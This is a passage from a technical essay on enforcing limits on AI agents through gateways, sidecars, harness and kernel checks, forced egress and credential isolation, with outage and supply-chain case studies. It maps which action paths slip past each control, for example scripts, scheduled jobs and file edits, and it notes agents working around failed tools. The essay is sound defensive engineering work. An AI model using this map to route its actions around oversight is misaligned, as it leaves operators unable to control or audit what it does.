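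A network proxy also probably could not see everything on their list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent gateway cannot enforce rules on memory reads or on actions inside a code sandbox. A sidecar would see a memory read if the agent's memory were in a separate database, but not if it were a file on the agent's own disk. If a script opens its own encrypted connection to an outside site, the sidecar may detect the destination but not the contents.

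*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a narrower sidecar, for agents in healthcare, that addresses part of this problem. Like AgentCore's gateway, it holds the credentials for outside services and adds them to the agent's requests. It also restricts destinations, request rates and message sizes. The design responds to an audit that found keys scattered across the agents' configuration files. A hijacked agent could still send any request the sidecar permits, but it would have no key to copy and use elsewhere. This protection works only if the agent can't access the sidecar's memory and files, and Chandramouli and colleagues consider that separation weak when the two run side by side.

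Rules that span several agents are harder to enforce. Suppose the shop's agents share a refund budget of 5,000 pounds a day. Each sidecar tracks only its own agent's refunds, so 40 agents could each stay within the budget and together spend 200,000 pounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the sidecars enforce local rules and forward calls to a central gateway for rules such as budgets. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control plane approves an exact request and issues a signed grant, which the enforcement point checks before acting. Coordinated records prevent an agent from claiming the same allowance twice. In both designs, a central component has to keep the total, and agents cannot spend from the budget without it.

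### Late rules, old proxies and the control plane

Like local copies of OPA, the proxies in a mesh may receive a new rule at different times. Istio's developers recommend running more copies of istiod to shorten the delay. Istio's diagnostic command marks a proxy "SYNCED" if it has acknowledged the latest configuration and "STALE" if it has been sent an update but has not acknowledged it. A proxy that has lost its connection to istiod receives no updates and disappears from the list, so an administrator who looks only for "STALE" entries would miss it.

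Proxies can also receive an update and reject it. In a 2023 forum post, *Istio envoy LDS STALE on all the envoy proxy for 1 hour*, a user described every proxy in a mesh failing to acknowledge one kind of configuration for about an hour. One proxy's log showed 96 rejected updates of that kind. This is a single report about an old version, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But if the shop had just withdrawn an agent's access to refunds, the agent could still issue many of them in that hour.

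Services keep starting, stopping and moving, so large meshes have more updates to deliver. Istio 1.31, released in 2026, reduces this load in ambient mode. According to Istio, istiod now sends address changes only to the waypoints they affect instead of to every proxy.

Bellovin's remedy for out-of-date machines was to put a version date in each certificate and issue new certificates along with security patches. Other machines then treated any machine with an old certificate as an outsider. The refund service could similarly refuse calls from any agent whose sidecar had not yet received the new rules, but a slow rollout would then block refunds for every agent still waiting.

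The proxy software also needs upgrades. Upgrading a sidecar requires an application restart, so a busy team may put it off, and services end up running versions with different bugs and features. Ambient mode lets the platform team upgrade the shared proxies without touching the applications. The problem is worst with libraries, because each team has to rebuild and release its own applications. Chandramouli and colleagues consider the risk low if a company can update all its applications within hours, and high if it takes weeks or months.

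The control plane also remains central when enforcement is distributed. Proxies can keep applying their current rules while it is down, but nobody can change those rules, and a faulty rule can spread from it to every proxy. Anyone who takes it over can rewrite the limits for all the agents. None of NIST's ten threats covers this. Chandramouli and colleagues assume that nobody can reach the cluster directly, and that every change goes through a version-controlled repository where at least one other person approves it. A company that uses coding agents should check that assumption, because an agent that can both propose and approve changes in that repository can rewrite the rules for every agent, including itself.

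## Actions that never reach the checkpoint

A check can only stop an action that passes through it. Suppose the shop puts its email tool behind the gateway, with a rule that the support agent may email only the customer in the conversation. The agent can also run scripts. If the machine that runs them can connect to a mail server, a script can email anyone, and the gateway will neither block nor record the message.

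An agent can bypass the checkpoint even when no attacker is involved. If the email tool returns an error, a capable model may write a script to do the same job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the company secures agents that work on code repositories, warns that agents have "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for finishing their tasks.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

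Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure which of an agent's actions a control can check. They list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a control. One placement is a baseline with no control at all. The others are:

- a gateway in front of tool servers that communicate over HTTP
- the same gateway with forced egress, a network rule that blocks outgoing connections except those through an approved proxy
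- forced egress with every tool server behind the gateway, including those on the agent's own machine
- the harness's own permission checks
- those permission checks plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness
- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs must call to open a file, start a program or use the network

They worked out the result for each path under each placement. An action is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. It is "bypassed" if neither happens. Some results depend on how a company has set up its system. The three harness placements share a column here because their results are identical:

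| Path | Gateway alone | Forced egress, all tool servers behind the gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by code inside the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
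| Direct connection to another system | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a local helper program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call to a server that the harness started | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
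| Tool that calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Work passed to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job passed to a scheduler or background service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after the call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Effect of the model's output without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
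| Protocol operation other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

A plain gateway checks one path, the strongest gateway checks three, a harness check covers five and the kernel covers 13. Forcing outbound traffic through the gateway prevents direct outside connections, but the gateway still checks only HTTP tool calls unless the local tool servers are also behind it.

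Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel: operations by code inside the harness, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running, and requests from a tool server. Using both a gateway and a harness check does not cover these paths, because they pass through neither.

A company can settle many of the "depends" entries through its own configuration. For example, the harness covers a sub-agent that uses the same dispatcher or inherits the same rules. A gateway covers protocol operations other than tool calls only if it applies rules to them. AgentCore does not apply rules to MCP resources.

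Some of the table is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the file tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of an operation inside the harness. But Anthropic documents permission rules for those tools, so a harness can evidently check a call to one, even if it can't check each operation the tool's code then performs. The column for a harness check plus a gateway also looks too pessimistic, since it counts nested calls and other protocol operations as bypassed when the gateway alone might check them.

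The list also omits tools that run on the model vendor's servers, which even a kernel control on the shop's machines can't inspect.

### What the runs confirmed

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions under each placement. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly. The actions came from a replay instead of a live model, so they were the same in every run.

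Each control recorded its own decisions, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine. Software compared the two records. If the sensor recorded an effect with no matching decision, the software counted the action as a bypass. If a control reported a refusal, the software checked that the effect had not occurred. Each run began only after the control had refused a test action, because a control that has started may not be enforcing anything yet. The shop could run the same test whenever it restarts its gateway.

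The gateway runs matched the table. An enforcement module from Microsoft checked only HTTP tool calls when it ran alone. Adding forced egress also blocked the two direct network actions, and putting local tool servers behind the gateway let it check their calls too. Checks placed in the harness covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The plain gateway gave the same results with two independently written harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw.

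The kernel runs used ActPlane, a control for Linux by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026). It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message because it had no hooks that covered them. A hook is a point where the control can inspect an operation, and a kernel control covers only the operations it has hooks for. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a kernel control could cover, and the one that Toyoda and colleagues tested fell well short of that.

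ActPlane missed exactly the tool calls that the harness checks covered. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of control but did not run them together.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. Of the five paths that supposedly bypass everything below the kernel, the runs tested only one, operations by code inside the harness. The results for the other four are inferred from how the designs work. Those inferences are mostly sound, but a particular product could have a hook or setting that changes the result. The replay also can't show how often a real agent takes an unchecked path, and "checked" does not mean the control made the right decision.

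Even a harness that checks every tool call can let an action through at the wrong time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build harnesses. Five could pause for a human's approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. In the shop, the agent could email the customer that the money is on its way while the refund is still waiting for a manager's approval.

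When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action this way. The flaw had no effect in more natural customer-service conversations from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, because the models made their changes one at a time. A company's risk therefore depends heavily on whether its agent issues several actions at once.

### What a kernel check can and cannot judge

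A kernel control covers the most paths but gets the least information about each action. A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, and a harness check can also use the conversation. A kernel control works with file paths, network addresses and the history of each process. When the support agent requests a refund, the control might record that a program sent data to the refund service, but it could not distinguish a refund of 180 pounds from one of 1,800. It also receives events from unrelated programs on the same machine.

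*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, treats kernel controls as a backstop for a gateway or another check that has the context to judge whether an action fits the user's intent. Kernel controls lack that context, but they suit flat prohibitions, such as a ban on connecting to a particular address.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many rules each kind of check could enforce, using 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of the rules, 17% concerned only matters such as reasoning and writing style, and 38% required inspecting file contents, which ActPlane doesn't do. The remaining 45% concerned commands, file accesses, network connections or the order in which they happen, all of which a kernel control can observe.

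Checking in the kernel works much better for rules of that kind. In tests of 38 such rules, ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, while three systems that checked tool calls detected 34 to 40%. The tool-call systems almost always failed when the forbidden operation happened inside a program that looked harmless. Suppose a rule bans deleting order records and the agent runs a script called "tidy up". A check on the tool call can inspect only the command that starts the script, while the kernel can observe the deletion itself.

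The comparison favours ActPlane because the tests left out rules about file contents. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 cases where the agent had followed the rules, though the tool-call systems did so in 24 to 28.

A kernel control also has to return an explanation with each refusal. Operating systems ordinarily return only an error code, which doesn't identify the rule the agent broke. When Zheng and colleagues removed ActPlane's explanations, it still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when explanations were included.

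ActPlane can refuse some operations in advance. It can also kill a program after an operation, but killing a script that has already requested a refund won't recover the money.

### Keeping traffic on the gateway's path

A kernel control can't replace the refund limit, so the shop still needs a gateway or the refund service to judge each refund. It can make those checks much harder to avoid, using measures that each close different paths:

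| Measure | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Forced egress | Direct connections to unapproved destinations from programs inside the boundary | Local actions, misuse of approved destinations, programs outside the boundary |
| Tools that accept traffic only from the gateway | Direct calls to those tools, whichever program makes them | Local actions, other destinations, tools that the company can't configure this way |
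| Credentials held only by the gateway | Direct calls to services that require those credentials | Local actions, services that need no credential, services for which the agent has another credential |

Whatever forces an agent's network traffic through a checkpoint must be outside the agent's control. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes running an agent in a container (an isolated environment) with no network connection of its own. The agent can reach the network only through a local channel to a proxy outside the container. The proxy can restrict destinations, add credentials and log traffic. Proxy settings alone are not enough, because some programs ignore them.

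Such a proxy still lets the agent send data to every approved destination. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect what the agent sends. Every agent also needs a connection to its model, and if the shop has enabled the model vendor's web tools, they can fetch pages through the vendor's servers, where the shop's network rule has no effect.

A firewall or sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot agent applies to programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to MCP servers or setup steps. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers shell commands and the programs they start, but built-in web tools and local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox or container to cover all of these.

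Forced egress might still permit connections to the shop's internal network. The refund service should therefore accept connections only from the gateway, for example by requiring the gateway's certificate. Rose and colleagues' network requirements for zero trust include the same idea that resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point, apart from some infrastructure such as the servers that look up network names. The refund service would then also reject direct connections from a script, a scheduled job or another team's agent.

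This works well for services that the shop runs itself. An outside email provider may accept any request with a valid key, so the shop must keep the key away from the agent. If only the gateway has the key, a script can connect to the provider but cannot send email through the shop's account.

Copies of credentials can defeat this arrangement. GitHub warns that an agent with command-line access can search configuration files, logs and information about running programs for credentials. Anthropic notes that even read-only access to a code directory can expose passwords and keys. The shop therefore has to give the gateway new keys and remove the old ones from the agent's machine.

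GitHub's system combines several of these measures. Its agent runs in a container with no secrets, behind a firewall. A gateway in another container starts the MCP servers and has sole access to their credentials. A separate proxy holds the credentials for the model. Coding agents need many of the host machine's programs and files, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the host's file system and hides selected parts of it. GitHub lists the firewall, proxy and gateway as privileged components that the design has to trust.

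Khan built an external gate, SoundGate, to fix the flaw that let actions through during an approval pause. The gate holds every action submitted to it until the human decides. In Khan's tests, it blocked every violation on all six frameworks, provided that all actions went through it. The kernel forces network traffic through the gate, but files, shared memory and local messages between programs need further restrictions from the operating system.

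### The limits of Istio's traffic capture

Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns against relying on a service mesh for forced egress, even though the mesh redirects each service's traffic through a sidecar. The redirection handles only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, and administrators can exclude particular ports. A compromised application may also be able to remove the redirection or replace the sidecar, which is consistent with the moderate bypass risk that Chandramouli and colleagues assigned to sidecars.

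Istio's security boundary is that a client cannot bypass another pod's sidecar. The refund service's sidecar can therefore check requests from the support agent even if the agent has bypassed its own sidecar. But an agent that can run arbitrary scripts could bypass the agent sidecar Tran and colleagues propose, unless something outside the pod also restricts its traffic.

Traffic can also bypass Istio's shared exit, called an egress gateway. Istio's *Egress Gateways* states that Istio "cannot securely enforce" that all outgoing traffic uses the gateway, so a firewall or a Kubernetes network policy has to block the other routes. In the documentation's example, a pod without a sidecar can connect directly to a news site until a network policy is applied, after which the connection times out. The connection works again after the administrator adds a sidecar and routes the traffic through the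 egress gateway.

An earlier step in the same guide sends unencrypted web requests through the egress gateway, while encrypted requests still go directly to the site. A team that tested only unencrypted requests would conclude that its gateway was working, even though most modern web traffic is encrypted and would bypass it.

### Actions that need no network connection

A company might argue that a gateway with forced egress is enough, since money, email and customer data can leave an agent's machine only over the network. This is nearly right for the support agent if its scripts run in a container that holds no valuable files and that the shop discards after each conversation, because little that happens inside such a container can matter later.

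The argument fails when other systems use files the agent has changed. Suppose the agent's scripts can edit a spreadsheet of approved refunds, and the finance department's software pays everything on it each night. A script could change 180 pounds to 1,800 without opening a network connection. The finance software, which has permission to make payments, would then pay the larger amount. Forced egress on the agent's container would not prevent this, and the gateway would have no record of the change.

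Even with forced egress and all tool servers behind the gateway, seven of Toyoda and colleagues' 15 paths remain unchecked. They include file changes, programs that the harness starts, requests to local helpers, and scheduled jobs. Scheduled jobs are especially hard to check because a background service may run them later and outside the agent's group of processes.

Coding agents mostly act locally. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 rules from real projects into ActPlane's language, about 60% of the checks concerned running commands, 37% concerned writing files, and less than 1% concerned network connections. Many of these are workflow rules, such as running tests before committing code, so the figures don't measure security risk. But they show that a network control could enforce few of the rules developers write for coding agents.

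Forced egress also needs local restrictions to protect it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a compromised agent could escape its sandbox and gain network access if its file access isn't limited, and could send sensitive files elsewhere if its network access isn't limited. The shop's script tool needs both restrictions.

GitHub deals with some of the remaining risk by delaying the agent's changes. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can only propose updates. After it exits, separate software checks the type, number and content of the proposed updates. For instance, a project can allow at most three proposed code changes per run. Similarly, the shop could give the agent a copy of the refund spreadsheet and check each change against the order database before it reaches the finance software.

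Before claiming that its gateway covers all refunds, the shop has to test the other routes a refund request could take. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service, command-line programs and background workers among the routes that enforcement must cover, and excludes any route left uncovered from a claim of coverage. Running the gateway in log-only mode can reveal faulty rules and missing connections, but it can't show that the gateway would block anything. A more direct test is to have a script on the agent's machine request a one-penny refund straight from the refund service and confirm that no money moves.

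## When the checkpoint goes down or is taken over

Once the shop has closed every route to the refund service except the gateway, no agent can issue a refund while the gateway is down, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can issue refunds with its credentials. Engineers call both problems a "single point of failure", but the remedies differ. People usually notice an outage within minutes, and it ends when the gateway works again. A gateway that has been taken over may seem to work normally throughout, and restarting it doesn't make it trustworthy. Running more copies can shorten an outage, but if every copy holds the payment credential, an attacker has more places to steal it.

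### One gateway against ten separate checks

Suppose the shop's agents use ten tools, all behind one gateway that works 99.9% of the time. The gateway is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and during those hours all ten tools stop working.

Suppose each tool has its own check, also available 99.9% of the time, and the checks fail independently. The chance that all ten are working at a given moment is 0.999 to the power of ten, or about 99.0%. Each year, at least one tool is down for about 87 hours in total, but two or more are down at once for only about 24 minutes.

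| | One gateway | Ten independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year with at least one tool down | 8.8 | 87 |
| Hours a year with at least two tools down | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Hours a year with all ten tools down | 8.8 | Practically none |
| Downtime added up over the ten tools, in hours | 88 | 88 |

The total is the same in both designs, but centralizing the check makes the failures coincide. Whether that is worse depends on what the agents are doing. A refund conversation needs three tools, to read the order, pay the money and email the customer, and it fails if any of them is unavailable. Such conversations fail for 8.8 hours a year with one gateway and about 26 hours with three independent checks. The gateway is therefore better for a single agent that needs all its tools, but separate checks are usually safer for the company as a whole, because staff can cover for one broken tool by hand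 but not for ten at once.

The comparison assumes that a gateway is no more reliable than a per-tool check. A dedicated platform team might make a gateway much more reliable, as PayPal's reported 99.999% suggests. The comparison also assumes that the checks fail independently. If all ten query the same policy engine or rely on the same login service, they can fail together, with the same effect as a gateway failure.

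Using both designs reduces availability. If every refund has to pass the gateway and then the refund service's own check, and each is available 99.9% of the time, refunds stop for about 17.5 hours a year, instead of 8.8 with only one check.

Operators usually run several copies of a gateway to reduce downtime. If two copies are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for only about half a minute a year. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both copies, such as a bad rule that both load, those failures alone will stop all the tools for about 53 minutes a year. A third or fourth copy would hardly reduce that figure.

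### How Google's policy check failed worldwide

Google Cloud uses a system called Service Control to check that each request to its programming interfaces is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, which should keep a failure in one region from reaching the others. On 12 June 2025, Service Control failed in every region. Ventrata, a Google customer whose online checkout and payments were disrupted, included Google's full report in its notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

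Google introduced the fault two weeks earlier, on 29 May, when it released new code for additional quota checks. As a precaution, it released the code region by region. This didn't expose the fault because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed on them again.

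Google's engineers started work within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency switch to disable it, which they had used everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Identity and Access Management* lists 2 hours and 54 minutes for the service that manages customers' permissions. Knock-on effects continued until after 6 pm, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

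The outage also delayed Google's first notice to customers until about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it too.

BTW Media notes that the primary failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, although applications become brittle when they need a new machine, a changed setting or a credential decision. Agents behind a gateway are less protected from an outage because the gateway checks every call, so no refund can proceed while it is down.

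Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions from one another and to let requests through if a check fails. It also promised to copy global data in stages, even when the business urgently needs it everywhere at once, and to ship changes to critical programs switched off by default.

### How one file stopped Cloudflare's proxies

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of proxies that filter and speed up traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, it had what it called its worst outage since 2019. According to Cloudflare (2025), no attacker was involved. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot detector, which scores how likely each request is to come from a program. The file doubled in size, went out to every machine in the network, and exceeded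 a limit in the proxy software. The newer version of the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file.

The failures began at about 11:20. Diagnosis was slow because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced a bad one, so good and bad files alternated. The engineers suspected an attack, and suspected it more strongly when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had restored an older, working file everywhere by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06.

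Cloudflare's products failed in quite different ways during those hours:

| Product | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of the proxy | Returned errors | Visitors could not reach the sites |
| Older version of the proxy | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Customers with rules against bots blocked many real visitors |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Failed most new logins but left existing sessions alone | Nobody reached an application through a failed login |
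| Email Security | Lost one source of information about senders | Mail still arrived, but the filter caught less spam |

The older proxy's behaviour is the hardest to detect from outside because it was still responding, but with wrong answers. A gateway would fail in the same way if it lost its connection to the order database and treated every earlier refund total as zero. A monitor that tested only whether the gateway was responding would report no problem.

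In its emergency response, Cloudflare sent some internal traffic around the failing proxy, which reduced the damage from 13:05 onwards. The shop's engineers would be tempted to do the same during a gateway outage and might let agents call the refund service directly. That is much less dangerous if the refund service has its own check and somebody is responsible for closing the route afterwards.

Cloudflare promised to treat files from its own systems as cautiously as files from customers, to add more switches that turn features off worldwide, and to review how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

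### Copies that share a mistake

Google and Cloudflare both had far more copies of the failed component than the shop could afford. Copies protect against a broken machine or a lost building, because one machine's fault doesn't spread to the next. They didn't help here because each company's own distribution system sent the same bad data to every copy.

The problem extends beyond rules and software updates, as a power failure in London shows. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre lost its outside supply when an underground cable failed. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the site had two controllers to start its emergency generators, one active and one on standby, which ran identical logic and read the same sensors. Technicians had disconnected one of the two power feeds for repairs, but the sensors were on the supply side of the open switch and still detected voltage. Both controllers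 therefore treated the building as powered, and neither started the generators. The batteries, designed to last about five minutes, ran out. The disruption lasted just over six hours and spread to neighbouring data centres when displaced work exceeded their spare capacity.

The controllers' logic failed during maintenance, which Saltzer and Schroeder listed among the conditions a check must cover beyond normal running. A pair of gateways must also cover those conditions. If the shop tests its standby gateway only while the main one is working, it won't discover that both read refund totals from one database, or that both need the same login service to start.

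Two gateways from different vendors would be less likely to share a fault. But the shop would have to write the 200-pound rule twice and keep the two versions consistent, and a mistake in either could let a bad refund through. Most companies are better off using one product and controlling how changes reach its copies.

### Refusing or allowing when a check cannot finish

A check fails closed if it refuses an action when it cannot reach a decision, and fails open if it lets the action through. Google's promise to fail open makes sense for quotas, because if the quota check stops working for an hour, some customers exceed their allowance, which does Google far less harm than a worldwide outage. Failing open would be reckless for a refund limit, because money sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

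Whether to allow or refuse an action when a check is unavailable should therefore be set for each rule, not once for the whole gateway. The shop could let agents look up orders when the counter used to limit lookups is unavailable, but refuse refunds when the refund total is unavailable. PayPal's gateway makes a similar distinction. If a refund is refused, the harness can pass it to a member of staff, so the customer may still get the money.

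Failing open also lets anyone who can break the check get past it. An attacker might flood the gateway until its refund check times out. Agents could do the same without bad intent, because many harnesses retry failed calls, and 40 agents retrying at once add to the load that caused the failure. If the check then fails open, one of those retries will eventually get a forbidden refund through.

A gateway can also fail open while it is running normally. According to agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, when agentgateway cannot evaluate a rule's condition, it treats the condition as false. A "require" rule then refuses the request, but a "deny" rule doesn't apply, so the request continues. Guan's finding about requests that were too long for agentgateway is one case of this behaviour.

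Suppose the shop wants only callers with the role of support agent to pass. These two rules look equivalent:

```yaml
- deny: 'jwt.role != "support-agent"'
- require: 'jwt.role == "support-agent"'
```

They agree on every token that contains a role and disagree on a token without one. With each rule used alone, the results are:

| Role in the caller's token | "Deny" rule | "Require" rule |
|---|---|---|
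| Support agent | Lets the request through | Lets the request through |
| Marketing | Refuses | Refuses |
| None | Lets the request through | Refuses |

A developer who tested the "deny" rule with one right and one wrong role would conclude that it worked. The problem would appear later, perhaps when another team's login service issued tokens without roles. agentgateway's *Authorization* now recommends against "deny" rules for most purposes. For people who must use them, it recommends checking only facts that every request has, such as its address.

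The same documentation describes a mistake with the opposite effect. If an administrator writes a rule about the caller's token but forgets to turn on token checking, the rule has no token information to read, and the gateway refuses all traffic. The gateway still reports the policy as accepted and attached, but that status confirms only that it received the policy. To find out whether the policy works, the shop has to send a refund request that should pass, one that should be refused, and one that lacks the fact the rule checks.

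### Getting a new rule out safely

A staged rollout applies a change to a few copies of a system, waits for signs of trouble, and then updates the rest. If the shop runs ten copies of its gateway and updates one first, a rule that would break every refund breaks only about a tenth of them until somebody withdraws it.

Google rolled out its code in stages, but the policy data that triggered its outage went everywhere in seconds. A company has to stage its rules and data as carefully as its code, because a rule can stop a gateway as completely as a bug can. The rollout also has to test whatever changed. Google's new code spent two weeks in production without running the line that failed. So the shop should send its test refunds through the first updated copy before it updates the second.

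Staging is a drawback when the change takes permission away. If an agent starts sending refunds to the wrong customers, the shop wants to stop it everywhere at once, but a staged rollout leaves nine copies under the old rule at first. Similarly, Cloudflare distributed its bot file so fast because attackers change their methods quickly. The shop can keep a separate emergency switch that can only block an agent or a tool. It can test the switch in advance and use it without a staged rollout, since a mistaken use can at worst stop legitimate work.

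A second protection is to keep the last-known-good rules when a new file is faulty, as PayPal's gateway does. Cloudflare's engineers had to do this by hand, and they began working to restore the earlier file at 13:37, more than two hours after the failures started. If the proxy had rejected the oversized file itself, it would probably have carried on with slightly outdated bot scores without visitors noticing. The shop's gateway should also save the good file to disk so that it has usable rules after a restart.

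This protection works only if the gateway can detect that the new file is faulty. If somebody types two extra zeros and raises the refund limit to 20,000 pounds, the file is still valid, and every copy of the gateway will load it. Automated checks before release can catch some of these errors, for example by requiring a second person's approval for any change that more than doubles a limit.

Old rules also become less accurate the longer a gateway relies on them. In July 2025, a technician at a Google data centre disconnected the wrong network switch and cut off the network's control plane. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's report, describes how the network kept running at first, as designed, but then failed because its information was out of date. Some services had problems for nearly two hours. The shop could set a maximum age for its rules, after which the gateway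 would still allow order lookups but refuse refunds. A one-hour limit would cover most short outages of the system that distributes the rules, and would restrict how long an agent could keep using permission that the shop had withdrawn.

Recovery needs planning too, because calls that failed during an outage tend to be retried at the same time. Cloudflare's dashboard failed a second time, from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it. Google now plans to make its systems use randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Agent harnesses should do the same. People repairing the gateway also need a way in that doesn't pass through it. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page depended on a product that was down.

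### When the gateway itself is hostile

An attacker who controls the gateway doesn't need to bypass it, and can change the 200-pound limit instead. Attackers can also tamper with a gateway's software before users install it, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that gives applications one interface to many vendors' models, and developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March, two new versions containing malware appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server that the project did not control. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process, which apparently gave the attackers the means to publish the false versions.

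The sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the package repository and breaks the time down into 79 minutes before the first report and another 72 before the quarantine. During that time, people and automated systems downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. That isn't a count of victims, because one company's build system may download a package many times a day.

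PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Installations that specified an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which uses a set version of every package it includes. PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's exact version and fingerprint, and a "cooldown" that postpones any version less than, say, three days old. The bad LiteLLM versions were gone within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to combine it with a scanner that identifies such fixes and lets them through early.

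LiteLLM told anyone who had installed a bad version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. On a gateway, those credentials could include the keys to every model vendor and tool the company uses. A machine that ran only the refund service would have exposed fewer. But separate checks are no protection if they all include the same package. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers could install the package as a component, so a company could have been affected without choosing LiteLLM as its gateway.

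Docker's MCP Gateway had a different weakness. It runs tool servers in containers, partly to isolate them from the rest of the machine. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) described a flaw that let a malicious container image run code outside the container and access the machine's files. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) adds that the code would run as root, the account with full control. The user first had to select the malicious image or use a catalogue that included it. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and affected every version from 0.21.0 until the fix in 0.42.2.

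The advisories report a flaw, not an attack, so they are weaker evidence of real damage than the LiteLLM case. But they do show a risk in the gateway's job, which requires it to read descriptions, results and settings from the tools it controls, some of which may be hostile. Each format it reads requires more code, and a mistake in that code could give an attacker control of the gateway. Partly for this reason, Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small enough to test completely, and every feature a vendor adds to a gateway makes complete testing harder.

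### What it takes to trust a gateway again

Governments were dealing with compromised checkpoints before AI agents existed. In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 25-03*, about Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances, which many organizations use as firewalls and as entry points for remote staff. The directive warned that attackers were using previously unknown flaws to run code on the devices without logging in. They could also alter a device's read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades.

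CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the following day to check their public-facing hardware appliances for signs of compromise. They had to disconnect any compromised device from the network at once but leave it switched on so investigators could examine it. Within days, they also had to permanently remove devices close to the end of Cisco's support. They had to update the rest to current software and install later updates within 48 hours of release.

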